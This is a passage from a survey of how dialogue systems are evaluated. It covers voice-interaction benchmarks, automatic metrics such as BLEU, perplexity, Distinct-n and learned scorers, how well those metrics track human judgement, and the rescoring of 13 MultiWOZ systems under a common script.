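| Full-Duplex-Bench v2 | Conversations over several turns with an automated examiner, including corrections and safety |
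| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 | Use of software tools while the user hesitates or interrupts |
| FD-Bench | Interruptions, delays and robustness, in scenarios from a configurable generator |
| MTR-DuplexBench | Timing, reply quality, instruction following and safety over several rounds |
| Easy Turn test set | Whether a system can tell a finished turn from an unfinished one, an acknowledgement or a cue to wait |

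Full-Duplex-Bench and FD-Bench have similar names, but they come from different teams and measure different things. Lu and colleagues complain that papers sometimes mention "FD-Bench" without specifying which of the two.

New benchmarks for voice systems keep appearing, and *InteractionBench* (2026) cites at least eight others. Several recent ones test whole tasks. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a simulated user adds or withdraws requests while the agent is still working. *DuplexWorld* (2026) has 156 scenarios, including navigation, and *μ-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that several users share. According to *DuplexWorld*, the earlier benchmark τ-Voice showed that under realistic audio conditions voice agents keep only 30 to 45% of the ability that text agents show on identical tasks.

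Full-Duplex-Bench v1 is the closest to a common reference. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that the benchmark's main measure is the share of samples in which the system takes the turn, which should be low when the user pauses and high when the user has finished. The benchmark has only 727 samples, including 119 for ends of turns and 55 for acknowledgements. On ends of turns, several versions of the models in *D2* scored 99.2% and others scored 100%, probably a difference of one sample.

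Lu and colleagues identify three general gaps. Almost all the test audio is pre-recorded, so the user doesn't react to what the system does, and even the examiner in v2 follows scripted families of tasks. Most of the audio is English with telephone or video-call sound, and there is no standard way to report results for mobile phones in noisy places or for Chinese. And no benchmark checks whether a system's behaviour in mid-turn depends on what the user is saying. A system that alternates between listening and speaking in fixed blocks could stop quickly after an interruption and score well without processing what the user said. They also find that no benchmark focuses on long stretches of simultaneous speech, and only v2 partly covers them.

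Benchmarks published since the survey have narrowed the first two gaps. The French, Japanese and Indian ones widen the range of languages, and the simulated user in *Joi-Bench-Task* speaks live to the agent. Live conversations are harder to compare, but a recorded user's next line may not fit what the system has just said. Fukuda and colleagues tested how much the preceding conversation matters. They measured the difference between how often a system takes the turn when the user has finished and when the user has only paused. For Moshi, the difference rose from 2.5 percentage points when the test began with the current turn to 54 points when the system first received both sides of the earlier conversation. For a Japanese version of Moshi, it fell from 46.5 points to 26.8.

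They also calculate the share of turns taken differently, because the original method can count speech from before the moment in question. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from Full-Duplex-Bench, even though both have the same name.

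## Automatic metrics that share a name but not a meaning

Two papers can report the same automatic metric on the same test set but calculate it differently, often without giving the details. The score may also have little to do with how good people find the replies.

Papers on open-domain systems commonly use four families of metric: BLEU, perplexity, Distinct-n and Recall@k. Task-oriented papers also use Inform and Success rates, which measure how often the system finds a suitable entry and gives the user the details they asked for. Many recent papers prompt a language model to do the scoring.

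### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in a system's output also occur in a reference response. For each phrase length *n*, usually from one word to four, it divides the number of matching phrases by the number of phrases in the output. A phrase can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" gains nothing. This gives a precision *pₙ* for each length, and

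$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score if the output (*c* words) is shorter than the reference (*r* words). BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of words.

Suppose the reference is "yes i would love that" and a system replies "i would love to see a film". Three of the reply's seven words match, as do two of its six word pairs and one of its five triples, but none of its four-word phrases. BLEU-2 is 0.38, but BLEU-4 is zero because it is a geometric mean and one of its terms is zero. Programs avoid this by smoothing. If the program counts the missing match as a tenth of a match, BLEU-4 becomes 0.16. If it adds one to the counts for pairs and longer phrases, BLEU-4 becomes 0.33. The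 same reply can therefore have a BLEU-4 score of 0, 16 or 33 on the usual 100-point scale.

Smoothing hardly matters in translation, where researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and rarely find zeros, but other settings do. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, took one translation system from a 2017 competition and changed only the scoring. Adding a second reference raised its English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Changing the tokenisation (how a program splits text into words and punctuation) moved the scores by about one point on average and by up to 1.8. Ignoring capital letters usually added about another point. The German–English output scored 31.2 with one common combination of settings and 34.2 with another, and many published gains are smaller than this 3-point difference. Post also tried to work out which settings seven well-cited papers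 had used, but they remained unclear for four of the papers.

BLEU rewards reuse of the reference's words, and related metrics do much the same. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and F1 combines the share of the output's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the output. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scored a "system" that produced the ten most common tokens in the dataset, including "i", "the" and a full stop, whatever the user had said. Its F1 was 25.6, 3.6 points higher than that of a trained model.

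### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model the conversation so far, and it assigns a probability to each token of the human reply. (A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, often a fragment of a word.) For *N* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid \text{conversation},\ t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The calculation doesn't use the system's own replies.

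Suppose two models each give the same 20-word reply a total log-probability of −60, so they predict it equally well. If the first model works in whole words, its perplexity is exp(60/20), or 20.1. If the second splits the same words into 30 pieces, its perplexity is exp(60/30), or 7.4. A reader comparing two papers that reported these figures would think the second model was far better.

Dividing both totals by the same quantity, such as the number of words or bytes, removes most of the difference. Dividing by words gives both models a perplexity of 20.1, and if the reply is 100 bytes long, dividing by bytes gives both 0.87 bits per byte. The lm-eval toolkit reports bits per byte along with word-level and byte-level perplexity, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that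 several published results on enwik8, a standard test file, are labeled "bits per character" but are in bits per byte.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared denominator is enough to make models with different tokenisers comparable. A model can usually build a word from several different sequences of pieces, but the tokeniser produces only one of them, so the score leaves out any probability the model gives to the others. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) accepts the resulting approximation and divides by the number of words. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) treats the tokeniser as part of the model and considers comparisons valid only between models that share a tokeniser. *Paloma* (2023) recommends a single fixed vocabulary where possible and bits per byte otherwise. Bits per byte is probably good enough to detect a large gap between two models,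 but a gap of a few percent could come from the tokenisers.

Perplexity also requires access to the model's probabilities. A system that picks its replies from an existing set may not produce these probabilities, and outsiders often can't get them for a commercial system.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n measures variety, and researchers use it because chatbots tend to fall back on replies such as "I don't know". It is the number of different phrases of *n* words in a system's output divided by the total number of such phrases:

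$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word phrases}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-word phrases}}$$

Distinct-1 divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it can be computed either for each reply and then averaged, or once over all replies pooled together. If a chatbot answers three users with "i don't know", the average over single replies is a perfect 1, because no word repeats within a reply. The pooled replies contain three different words out of nine, which gives 0.33.

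Distinct-n also falls as the output gets longer. Imagine a program that picks words at random from a list of 1,000. After 1,000 words it will have used about 632 different ones, for a Distinct-1 of 0.63. After 2,000 it will have used about 865, for a score of 0.43, although it still chooses words the same way. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same drop in film subtitles. They warn that developers can easily control the length of replies with a decoding setting, so a model may appear more varied just because it writes less.

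Their corrected version divides by the number of different words that random choice would produce at that length, so the imaginary program scores about 1 both times. When they tested both versions on ten methods of generating dialogue, the correction raised the rank correlation with crowdworkers' ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Ten methods are too few to establish a gain of 0.03, and on Twitter data the corrected score still fell with length. Neither version measures whether the replies make sense, so the program that picks words at random would score very well.

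### Recall@k

For Recall@k, or Hits@k, the system ranks a list of candidates that includes the real next message. Over *M* test conversations,

$$\text{Recall}_n@k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_i \le k]$$

where *n* is the number of candidates and the bracket counts 1 if the real message is among the system's top *k*. A longer list lowers a competent system's score as well as a guesser's. Suppose a system scores the real reply about as highly as the best of ten randomly chosen wrong ones. Its chance of putting the real reply first is then 10/(10 + *n* − 1).

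| Candidates | Recall@1 by guessing | Recall@1 of the same competent system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

The choice of wrong replies also matters. ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for chatbots with an assigned personality, used 19 wrong replies drawn at random from other conversations, as *TransferTransfo* (2019) describes. Wrong replies on the same topic would be harder to reject. Some random replies might suit the conversation, but the metric still counts them as wrong.

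Few systems produce every kind of score. ConvAI2 used perplexity, Hits@1 and F1, but *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) gives all three scores for only three of the top 13 teams. The second-placed team has no Hits@1 score and the fourth-placed team has only Hits@1, so they have no score in common. The organisers ranked each team by its best position on any one metric.

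### Word overlap and human judgement

Researchers borrowed BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE from translation and summarisation, where they agree reasonably well with human judgement. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether this also holds for dialogue. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu technical support chats and collected five replies to each. One was a random message, three came from different systems and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. These are some of the rank correlations with the average human rating:

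| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be chance, and by that standard none of the nine metrics tested showed a relation with human ratings on Ubuntu. The metrics based on word vectors still separated the systems clearly. On Ubuntu, one system scored 0.58 on average word vectors and another 0.13, with very small margins of error. A paper could have presented that gap as a decisive win, though the metric had no measurable relation to human ratings.

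The best Twitter results were partly an artefact. Each message in the data began with a speaker marker unrelated to its content. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), a group that overlaps with the first, removed the markers and scored the same replies again in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. The rank correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.07, and none of the overlap metrics they rescored had a significant correlation. They concluded that BLEU's matching word pairs had depended on the markers.

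The case against word-overlap metrics is weaker in some settings. Liu, Lowe and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a task-oriented system only has to put an already planned message into words, since there are fewer good ways to do that, but they didn't test this. Later studies of open-domain replies found higher correlations with human ratings, especially when some of the systems were poor. On one set of replies, Mehri and Eskenazi measured correlations of 0.29 for BLEU-2 and 0.34 for METEOR.

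### Metrics trained to imitate human raters

Lowe and colleagues went on to train a metric, ADEM, on human ratings. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. ADEM turns the conversation, the reference response and the system's reply into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top} M \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top} N \hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

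Training adjusts the matrices *M* and *N* to bring the score close to the human rating, and *α* and *β* set the scale. A reply gets a high score if its vector fits those of the conversation and the reference. On 616 test replies, the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2.

ADEM was much weaker at scoring new systems, which is mostly what people would use it for. Lowe and colleagues retrained it several times, each time leaving out one source of replies and testing only on replies from that source. The average correlation fell to 0.15, and for one system it was 0.03.

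Sai, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then tried to fool ADEM, using Twitter conversations in which people had given the real replies an average of 4 or more out of 5. ADEM gave these replies an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34, and the average stayed the same when Sai and colleagues reversed the order of the words. Answering every message with "fantastic! how are you?" scored 3.18, and repeating the user's own words scored 3.03, both higher than the real replies. They argue that the scores are bunched partly because ADEM's formula pushes the vectors for different replies close together.

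USR, from Mehri and Eskenazi, needs neither ratings nor a reference response to train its parts. The language model RoBERTa, further trained on the conversations being evaluated, estimates how likely each word of a reply is. Another version is trained to distinguish the real next message from a random one, which tests whether a reply fits. A regression combines the results into an overall score. Six dialogue researchers rated replies from two datasets, and USR's rank correlations with their ratings were 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.34 and 0.25 for METEOR, the best older metric. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for choosing between versions of a model during development, and explicitly advise against using it to claim that one system is better than another.

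### Testing 23 metrics side by side

ADEM's developers tested it on Twitter replies they had collected, and USR's developers tested theirs on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Other groups published many more metrics between 2019 and 2021, mostly tested on their own sets of rated replies, so the metrics became as hard to compare as the chatbots. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri ran 23 metrics on ten datasets of rated replies or conversations in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021). They used the developers' own trained versions where possible and trained three metrics themselves. They left out perplexity because they had the replies but not the models that generated them. Four datasets had no reference responses, so they could only be used with metrics that don't need one.

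These are rank correlations with human ratings of single replies. GRADE is another metric from the period, and its developers collected the ratings in the second and third columns.

| Metric | Topical-Chat (USR's data) | ConvAI2 (GRADE's data) | DailyDialog (GRADE's data) | Twitter (from the competition DSTC6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
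| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

GRADE is three times as good as METEOR on ConvAI2 but clearly worse on Topical-Chat and Twitter. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the dialogue systems being evaluated. The Topical-Chat and Twitter replies come from fairly simple models, whose bad replies are often so irrelevant that counting shared words is enough to catch them. GRADE's data include stronger models, which make subtler mistakes.

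They also found that most metrics do best on the data their developers first tested them on. HolisticEval, for example, had a correlation of 0.76 on its own developers' ratings and −0.12 on Topical-Chat. But USR and GRADE both did better on a dataset that neither team had made, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.62. That dataset's conversations come from DailyDialog, as do those on which USR scored 0.06. One likely reason for the higher scores is that the dataset includes replies by people as well as by a simple system, and good replies are easier to tell from bad ones when their quality varies widely. So a metric's published correlation also depends on which replies its developers chose to have rated.

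The labels on correlations can also be wrong. Mehri and Eskenazi, and Yeh and colleagues, both report rank and linear correlations for METEOR on Topical-Chat. Both give the numbers 0.34 and 0.39, but under opposite headings, and their BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L correlations are reversed in the same way. One of the papers must have swapped its columns, which makes METEOR look somewhat better or somewhat worse than it was.

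To compare systems, a metric has to put their average scores in the right order, which is easier than judging single replies because errors partly cancel out. FlowScore, another of the 23 metrics, had a correlation of only 0.14 with ratings of individual conversations from the DSTC9 competition but 0.90 with the average ratings of the competition's 20 systems. This improvement is the study's best argument for automatic metrics, but not all of them show it. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, did best on single replies from DSTC6 but had a correlation of only 0.27 across that competition's 11 systems. Many of the other results for whole systems mean little because the datasets include so few systems. Two of GRADE's three datasets have two systems each, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

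### Agreement among the best systems

Most researchers want to compare a new system with other good ones. In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, MMSMR, for studying how metrics behave in such comparisons. They trained 1,750 small chatbots with different settings, generated replies in eight ways, and scored the output with many metrics against several human-written references for each prompt. They also included six larger public models.

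Their correlations are between one metric and another, and they left human ratings for later work. Across all the systems, some metrics, including METEOR, agreed poorly with most of the others, and in many settings the correlations were negative. Among systems in the best 1% on at least one metric, the correlations were generally much weaker still. On one test set, 48% of the systems were in the top 10% on at least one metric, when perfect agreement between the metrics would have made it 10%. Nearly half could therefore have appeared in a paper as a top performer, given the right choice of metric.

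Some of this follows from the method, since correlations usually shrink when the range of quality narrows, and adding more metrics would raise the 48%. The top systems may also have been about equally good, since most were variants of one design. But published papers often compare similar systems too, and Khayrallah and colleagues cite earlier work on translation that found the same drop in correlation between metrics and human judgements.

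### What SacreBLEU fixes

Post's model for solving the problem of hidden settings was research on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Parsing researchers had been comparing scores across papers for almost thirty years. Their metric has many awkward details, such as whether punctuation counts, but everyone used the same program with the same settings file.

SacreBLEU, the program that Post released, calculates BLEU from plain text. It downloads the official references for common translation test sets and splits both the output and the references into words by its own fixed rules. It also prints a short signature that records the program version and settings such as the test set, the number of references, the smoothing method and the treatment of capitals.

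This stops authors from processing the references in their own way, which Post found to be the main cause of incompatible scores. It also records which version of a test set they used. One popular English–German set has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004, and many authors hadn't said which they used. Scores with identical signatures are comparable. If the signatures differ, for instance because one score uses two references, readers can see that the scores are not comparable.

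The program only helps authors who use it properly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors still copied BLEU scores from other papers without knowing how the text had been processed, and often left out the program's signature. By 2025 the program was well established, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores.

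SacreBLEU would help less in dialogue than in translation. The test sets that its 2018 version downloaded were all for translation, so dialogue researchers would have to supply their own references, and two teams could still use different ones. It also would not make BLEU a better guide to quality, which Post says is not the paper's subject.

### Metrics in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older metrics on recent systems, including the counselling chatbots that Cho and colleagues reviewed and assistants with long-term memory. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a paper on chatbots with a set personality, reports F1, BLEU-4, perplexity and Hits@1 on ConvAI2 data, much the same metrics as the 2018 competition used. Liu, Sabour and colleagues called Distinct-n a de facto standard in 2022, but there is less evidence about its use since then.

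Meng and Chen report their main result using their own measure, ProfileAcc. They give the chatbot a target score on each of five personality traits, have it answer a 120-question personality test, and subtract the average gap between target and result from 100. They describe such scores as "protocol-specific proxies" and add outside benchmarks and a small human study because no single automatic measure is reliable enough. The older metrics allow some comparison with earlier papers, but for perplexity that comparison also depends on the tokeniser.

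## MultiWOZ: one dataset, one set of metric names, incomparable scores

Task-oriented dialogue researchers have shared a large dataset, MultiWOZ, since 2018. Its test set is fixed and papers that use it usually report the same three scores, but the published scores are not reliably comparable. When two researchers rescored 13 published systems with a single program in 2021, some scores moved by 18 points and several systems changed rank.

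### Conversations with a tourist office

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge. Crowdworkers played both parts, following the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person does the job that a machine will later do. The tourist received a goal in stages, such as finding a four-star hotel with free wifi, booking it for three people, and then finding a restaurant nearby. The clerk entered the tourist's requirements into a form that searched a database. These entries became the dialogue state, a running record of what the user wants.

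The dataset covers seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police), and two-thirds of the conversations involve more than one. The test set is 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. Another 1,000 are for validation, which researchers use to tune their systems, and the rest are for training. The training set has three and a half times as many conversations as the largest of the six earlier datasets in the paper's comparison. For the test and validation sets, Budzianowski and colleagues kept only conversations in which the clerk had met the whole goal, because they thought this would make comparisons fair.

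### Inform, Success and BLEU

In the usual test, a system receives a recorded conversation up to some point and writes the clerk's next reply. It does this for every clerk turn, normally continuing from the recorded conversation and not from its own earlier replies. A program then checks two things about each conversation *i*. V*ᵢ* is 1 if, for every domain in the user's goal, the last venue or train that the system offered meets the user's requirements. D*ᵢ* is 1 if the system mentioned every detail the user asked for, such as a postcode. Over *M* conversations,

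$$\text{Inform} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} V_i, \qquad \text{Success} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} V_i D_i$$

A system that finds the right hotel and restaurant but the wrong train fails on both scores, and Success can never be higher than Inform. The third score is BLEU, with the clerk's real reply as the only reference. Researchers use it here as a measure of fluency, and many papers add all three together:

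$$\text{Combined} = \text{BLEU} + \frac{\text{Inform} + \text{Success}}{2}$$

One point of BLEU counts as much as two points of Success in the combined score. The best baseline in the 2018 paper had an Inform rate of 71.3, a Success rate of 61.0 and a BLEU score of 18.9, for a combined score of 85.0.

Before scoring, researchers delexicalise the text by replacing names and values with placeholders, so that a system doesn't lose marks for getting a name slightly wrong. "The phone number of Roma is 01223 350000" might become "The phone number of NAME is PHONE". But a name placeholder doesn't identify the venue, so when the scoring program finds one, it searches the database with the dialogue state and treats the results as the system's offer. The scores therefore depend on the placeholders, the database and the search rules as well as on the system.

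### One reply in five styles

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) collected the test output of 13 systems. Seven are end-to-end systems, which work out the dialogue state themselves. The other six are policy optimisation systems, which receive the correct dialogue state and only have to decide what to say.

The delexicalisation program that came with MultiWOZ missed many values, so most teams wrote their own. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles among the 13 systems. The table shows how each style changes parts of their example, a reply that begins "Cafe jello gallery has a free entrance fee" and then gives the address and postcode. Placeholders are in capitals. The styles are named after systems that use them, and the last row is the style of MultiWOZ 2.2, a later version of the dataset.

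| Style | Opening of the reply | "13 magdalene street" | "cb30af" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDSA | ATTRACTION-NAME has a free entrance fee | ATTRACTION-ADDRESS | ATTRACTION-POSTCODE |
| DAMD | VALUE-NAME has a VALUE-PRICE entrance fee | VALUE-ADDRESS | VALUE-POSTCODE |
| AuGPT | ADDRESS has a free entrance fee | ADDRESS | POSTCODE |
| UniConv | ATTRACTION-NAME has a ATTRACTION-PRICERANGE entrance fee | 13 ATTRACTION-ADDRESS | ATTRACTION-POSTCODE |
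| LAVA | ATTRACTION-NAME has a free entrance fee | VALUE-COUNT ATTRACTION-ADDRESS | RESTAURANT-POSTCODE |
| MultiWOZ 2.2 | ADDRESS has a ENTRANCEFEE entrance fee | ADDRESS | POSTCODE |

Some of these are plain mistakes. LAVA's style gives the café a restaurant's postcode, and two styles treat its name as an address.

Each team also used its own version of the clerks' replies as the references for BLEU. Suppose a system trained on DAMD's style reproduces the opening perfectly. It would score 1 against a reference in DAMD's style. Against a reference in HDSA's style, if each placeholder counts as one word, four of the system's six words and two of its five word pairs match, so its BLEU-2 is 0.52. Treating the two placeholders for the café's name as the same word raises this to 0.71.

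This reply is one of only eight in the test set that look different in all five styles. But about 71% of the replies contain a placeholder in at least one style, and only 17.52% of those are identical across all the systems.

Nekvinda and Dušek first translated every system's placeholders into a common list of 18 names, and then calculated BLEU against references in each style with SacreBLEU, the standard program that Post wrote for translation. These are some of the results:

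| System | HDSA-style references | DAMD-style references | AuGPT-style references | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 15.5 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| AuGPT | 15.5 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| SOLOIST | 15.1 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 16.5 |

DAMD beats AuGPT when the references are in DAMD's style, loses when they are in AuGPT's style, and ties when they are in HDSA's style. Most of the 13 systems scored best with references in the style they were trained on. The common list of names had already removed some of the differences between styles, so published scores were probably even less comparable than these.

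MultiWOZ's original BLEU program also splits text only at spaces, so it treats "street" and "street." as different words. Some teams ignored this, and others switched to another BLEU program.

### What counts as a suitable venue

For Inform and Success, the scoring program has to decide whether the system's search results fit the user's goal. Suppose a user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre and the system misses the word "cheap". Its search returns eight Italian restaurants in the centre, two of which are cheap. The published systems used three main rules for this:

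| Rule | Systems | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one search result at random and check it | DoTS, HDNO, SFN, UniConv, LAVA | Passes 25% of the time |
| Accept any overlap between the search results and the suitable venues | DAMD, MinTL, UBAR, LABES | Always passes |
| Accept only if all the search results are suitable | MarCo, HDSA | Always fails |

The original 2018 definition includes random picking, so the same replies can score differently each time the program runs. AuGPT's program checked the offered venues only at the end of the conversation.

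DAMD, MinTL, UBAR and LABES share much of their code, and their scoring programs had another lenient rule. Once the dialogue state contained a venue name or train number, the search ignored the user's other requirements. The recorded conversation often contains the right name because the human clerk has already mentioned it, so a system could copy the name and pass even if it had the user's other requirements wrong.

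The search also depends on the wording of the dialogue state. The original database does little to convert between different ways of writing the same value, so a system that writes "4pm" may not find a train listed at "16:00". This mostly hurts end-to-end systems, because policy optimisation systems receive values already in the right form.

### Correct answers in the evaluation

Some teams gave their systems correct answers during evaluation, probably by accident. *BORT* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an end-to-end system of the same name, reports that UBAR's developers searched the database with the correct dialogue state instead of the one UBAR had produced. When Sun, Bao and colleagues reran UBAR's released model with its own dialogue states, its Inform rate was 91.5 and its Success rate 77.4, compared with published rates of 95.4 and 80.7 on the same version of the dataset.

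Several evaluation programs needed the domain of each reply, because DAMD-style placeholders don't distinguish a hotel's phone number from a restaurant's. Some took the domain from the correct annotations. The database also doesn't record whether a room or table is free, since the organisers had sometimes told the clerk to refuse a booking. Some teams looked up the outcome in the recorded conversation, and others had their systems choose one at random.

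### Thirteen systems under one script

Nekvinda and Dušek then scored all 13 systems with the same program. It accepts a conversation only if all the search results are suitable, and it updates the offer only when a reply contains a venue name or train number. It recognises different spellings of the same value and uses the system's own output to identify each reply's domain.

| System | Inform, published | Inform, rescored | Success, published | Success, rescored |
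|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end** | | | | |
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| MinTL | 80.0 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
| LABES | 78.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DoTS | 86.7 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 68.7 |
| **Policy optimisation** | | | | |
| MarCo | 92.5 | 94.5 | 77.8 | 87.2 |
| HDSA | 82.9 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
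| HDNO | 92.8 | 93.3 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| UniConv | 84.7 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| LAVA | 97.5 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 93.5 |

Every end-to-end system lost points on both Inform and Success when rescored. SOLOIST lost only half a point on Success and so replaced UBAR as the best end-to-end system on that score. AuGPT's Inform rate went from about six points above SOLOIST's to about six points below. Among the policy optimisation systems, UniConv went from four points ahead of SFN on Success to 24 points behind.

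Much of the ranking stayed the same. Of the 21 possible pairs of end-to-end systems, three swapped places on Success and three on Inform, and LAVA led the policy optimisation systems on both scores before and after. The published figures were reliable enough to show whether LAVA was better than HDSA. But new papers usually compare their systems with the strongest recent ones, and the published figures were unreliable for those comparisons.

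To see why the scores had changed, Nekvinda and Dušek also ran a lenient version of their program. It accepted any overlap, ignored other requirements once a name was present, and used the correct domains. DAMD's Inform rate rose from 57.9 to 73.7, close to the published 76.3, so lenient rules account for most of its 18-point drop. Nekvinda and Dušek conclude that DAMD tracks the dialogue state poorly and that the lenient setup had hidden this. SOLOIST still had the highest Success rate among the end-to-end systems, at 76.2 to UBAR's 75.0.

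They also scored the human clerks' replies, using the correct dialogue states, and got 93.7 for Inform and 90.9 for Success. The test set was supposed to contain only conversations in which the clerk met the whole goal, so a perfect measure would have given nearly 100 for both. LAVA scored higher than the clerks. Differences between systems that score in the nineties may therefore reflect quirks of the annotations and the scoring script more than how well the systems help people.

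LAVA also reached its scores with very repetitive language. Its replies to the whole test set contain 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the clerks' replies. None of the three standard scores measures variety directly, so Nekvinda and Dušek suggest reporting it separately, as a sign of how natural a system would feel over longer use.

### Test goals that also occur in training

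Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the users' goals in the 1,000 test conversations also occur in the training or validation set. Every value in the test set, such as a type of food or an area of the city, also appears in at least one of those sets. Only 12 combinations of domain, attribute and value are new.

A system could in theory memorise the database during training and never search it, so the scores are poor evidence of how well it would work on another city's hotels. Everyone uses the same random split, so this doesn't favour any team, though a system that memorises easily might benefit more.

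### The remedies and their limits

Nekvinda and Dušek released their scoring program and the replies of all 13 systems in one format. They ask researchers to use standard implementations of the metrics, to score either ordinary text or text that everyone processed in the same way, to name the exact scripts they used, and to publish their systems' output. Publishing the output helps most in the long run, because anyone can then score an old system again without getting its code to work. Only four of the 12 systems whose code they had came with scripts for turning placeholders back into names and values, a step that a test with human raters would need.

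The rescoring has several weaknesses. HDNO and UniConv were trained on MultiWOZ 2.1 and the other policy optimisation systems on version 2.0, which matters because these systems receive the annotated dialogue state as input. Nekvinda and Dušek believe the effect is small compared with the differences between scripts, but they didn't measure it. They had to retrain DAMD and MinTL from public code and could generate only about 92% of LABES's replies. Because they relied on other teams' output, they couldn't calculate how much of each difference might be due to chance.

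Both researchers helped develop AuGPT, one of the systems they rescored. But its Inform score fell by nearly 15 points under their script, so they don't seem to have favoured it.

A common script doesn't fix the metrics' weaknesses either. Their BLEU score still uses a single reference per reply, and the MultiWOZ 2.2 placeholders still contain errors like the one in the café example, which they say should be corrected by hand. They consider human judgments and tests on whole conversations more important. Only two of the 13 papers included human evaluation of full conversations.

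### Versions and the public results table

The original annotations contained errors, and other groups have published corrected versions. MultiWOZ 2.1, by Eric and colleagues, has new dialogue states and explicit labels for what the clerk is doing in each turn. MultiWOZ 2.2, by Zang and colleagues, corrects the states in 17.3% of turns and writes values such as times in a consistent format. It also marks where each value occurs in the text, so delexicalisation requires less guesswork. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often use version 2.4.

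Better annotations are useful, but each version creates another evaluation setup. For most systems with published scores on both 2.0 and 2.1, the difference is a few points. LAVA's Success rate, however, fell from 94.8 on 2.0 to 83.6 on 2.1, about as much as the larger changes in the rescoring. Part of the drop may come from retraining the system, but it is some reason to doubt that version differences are always small.

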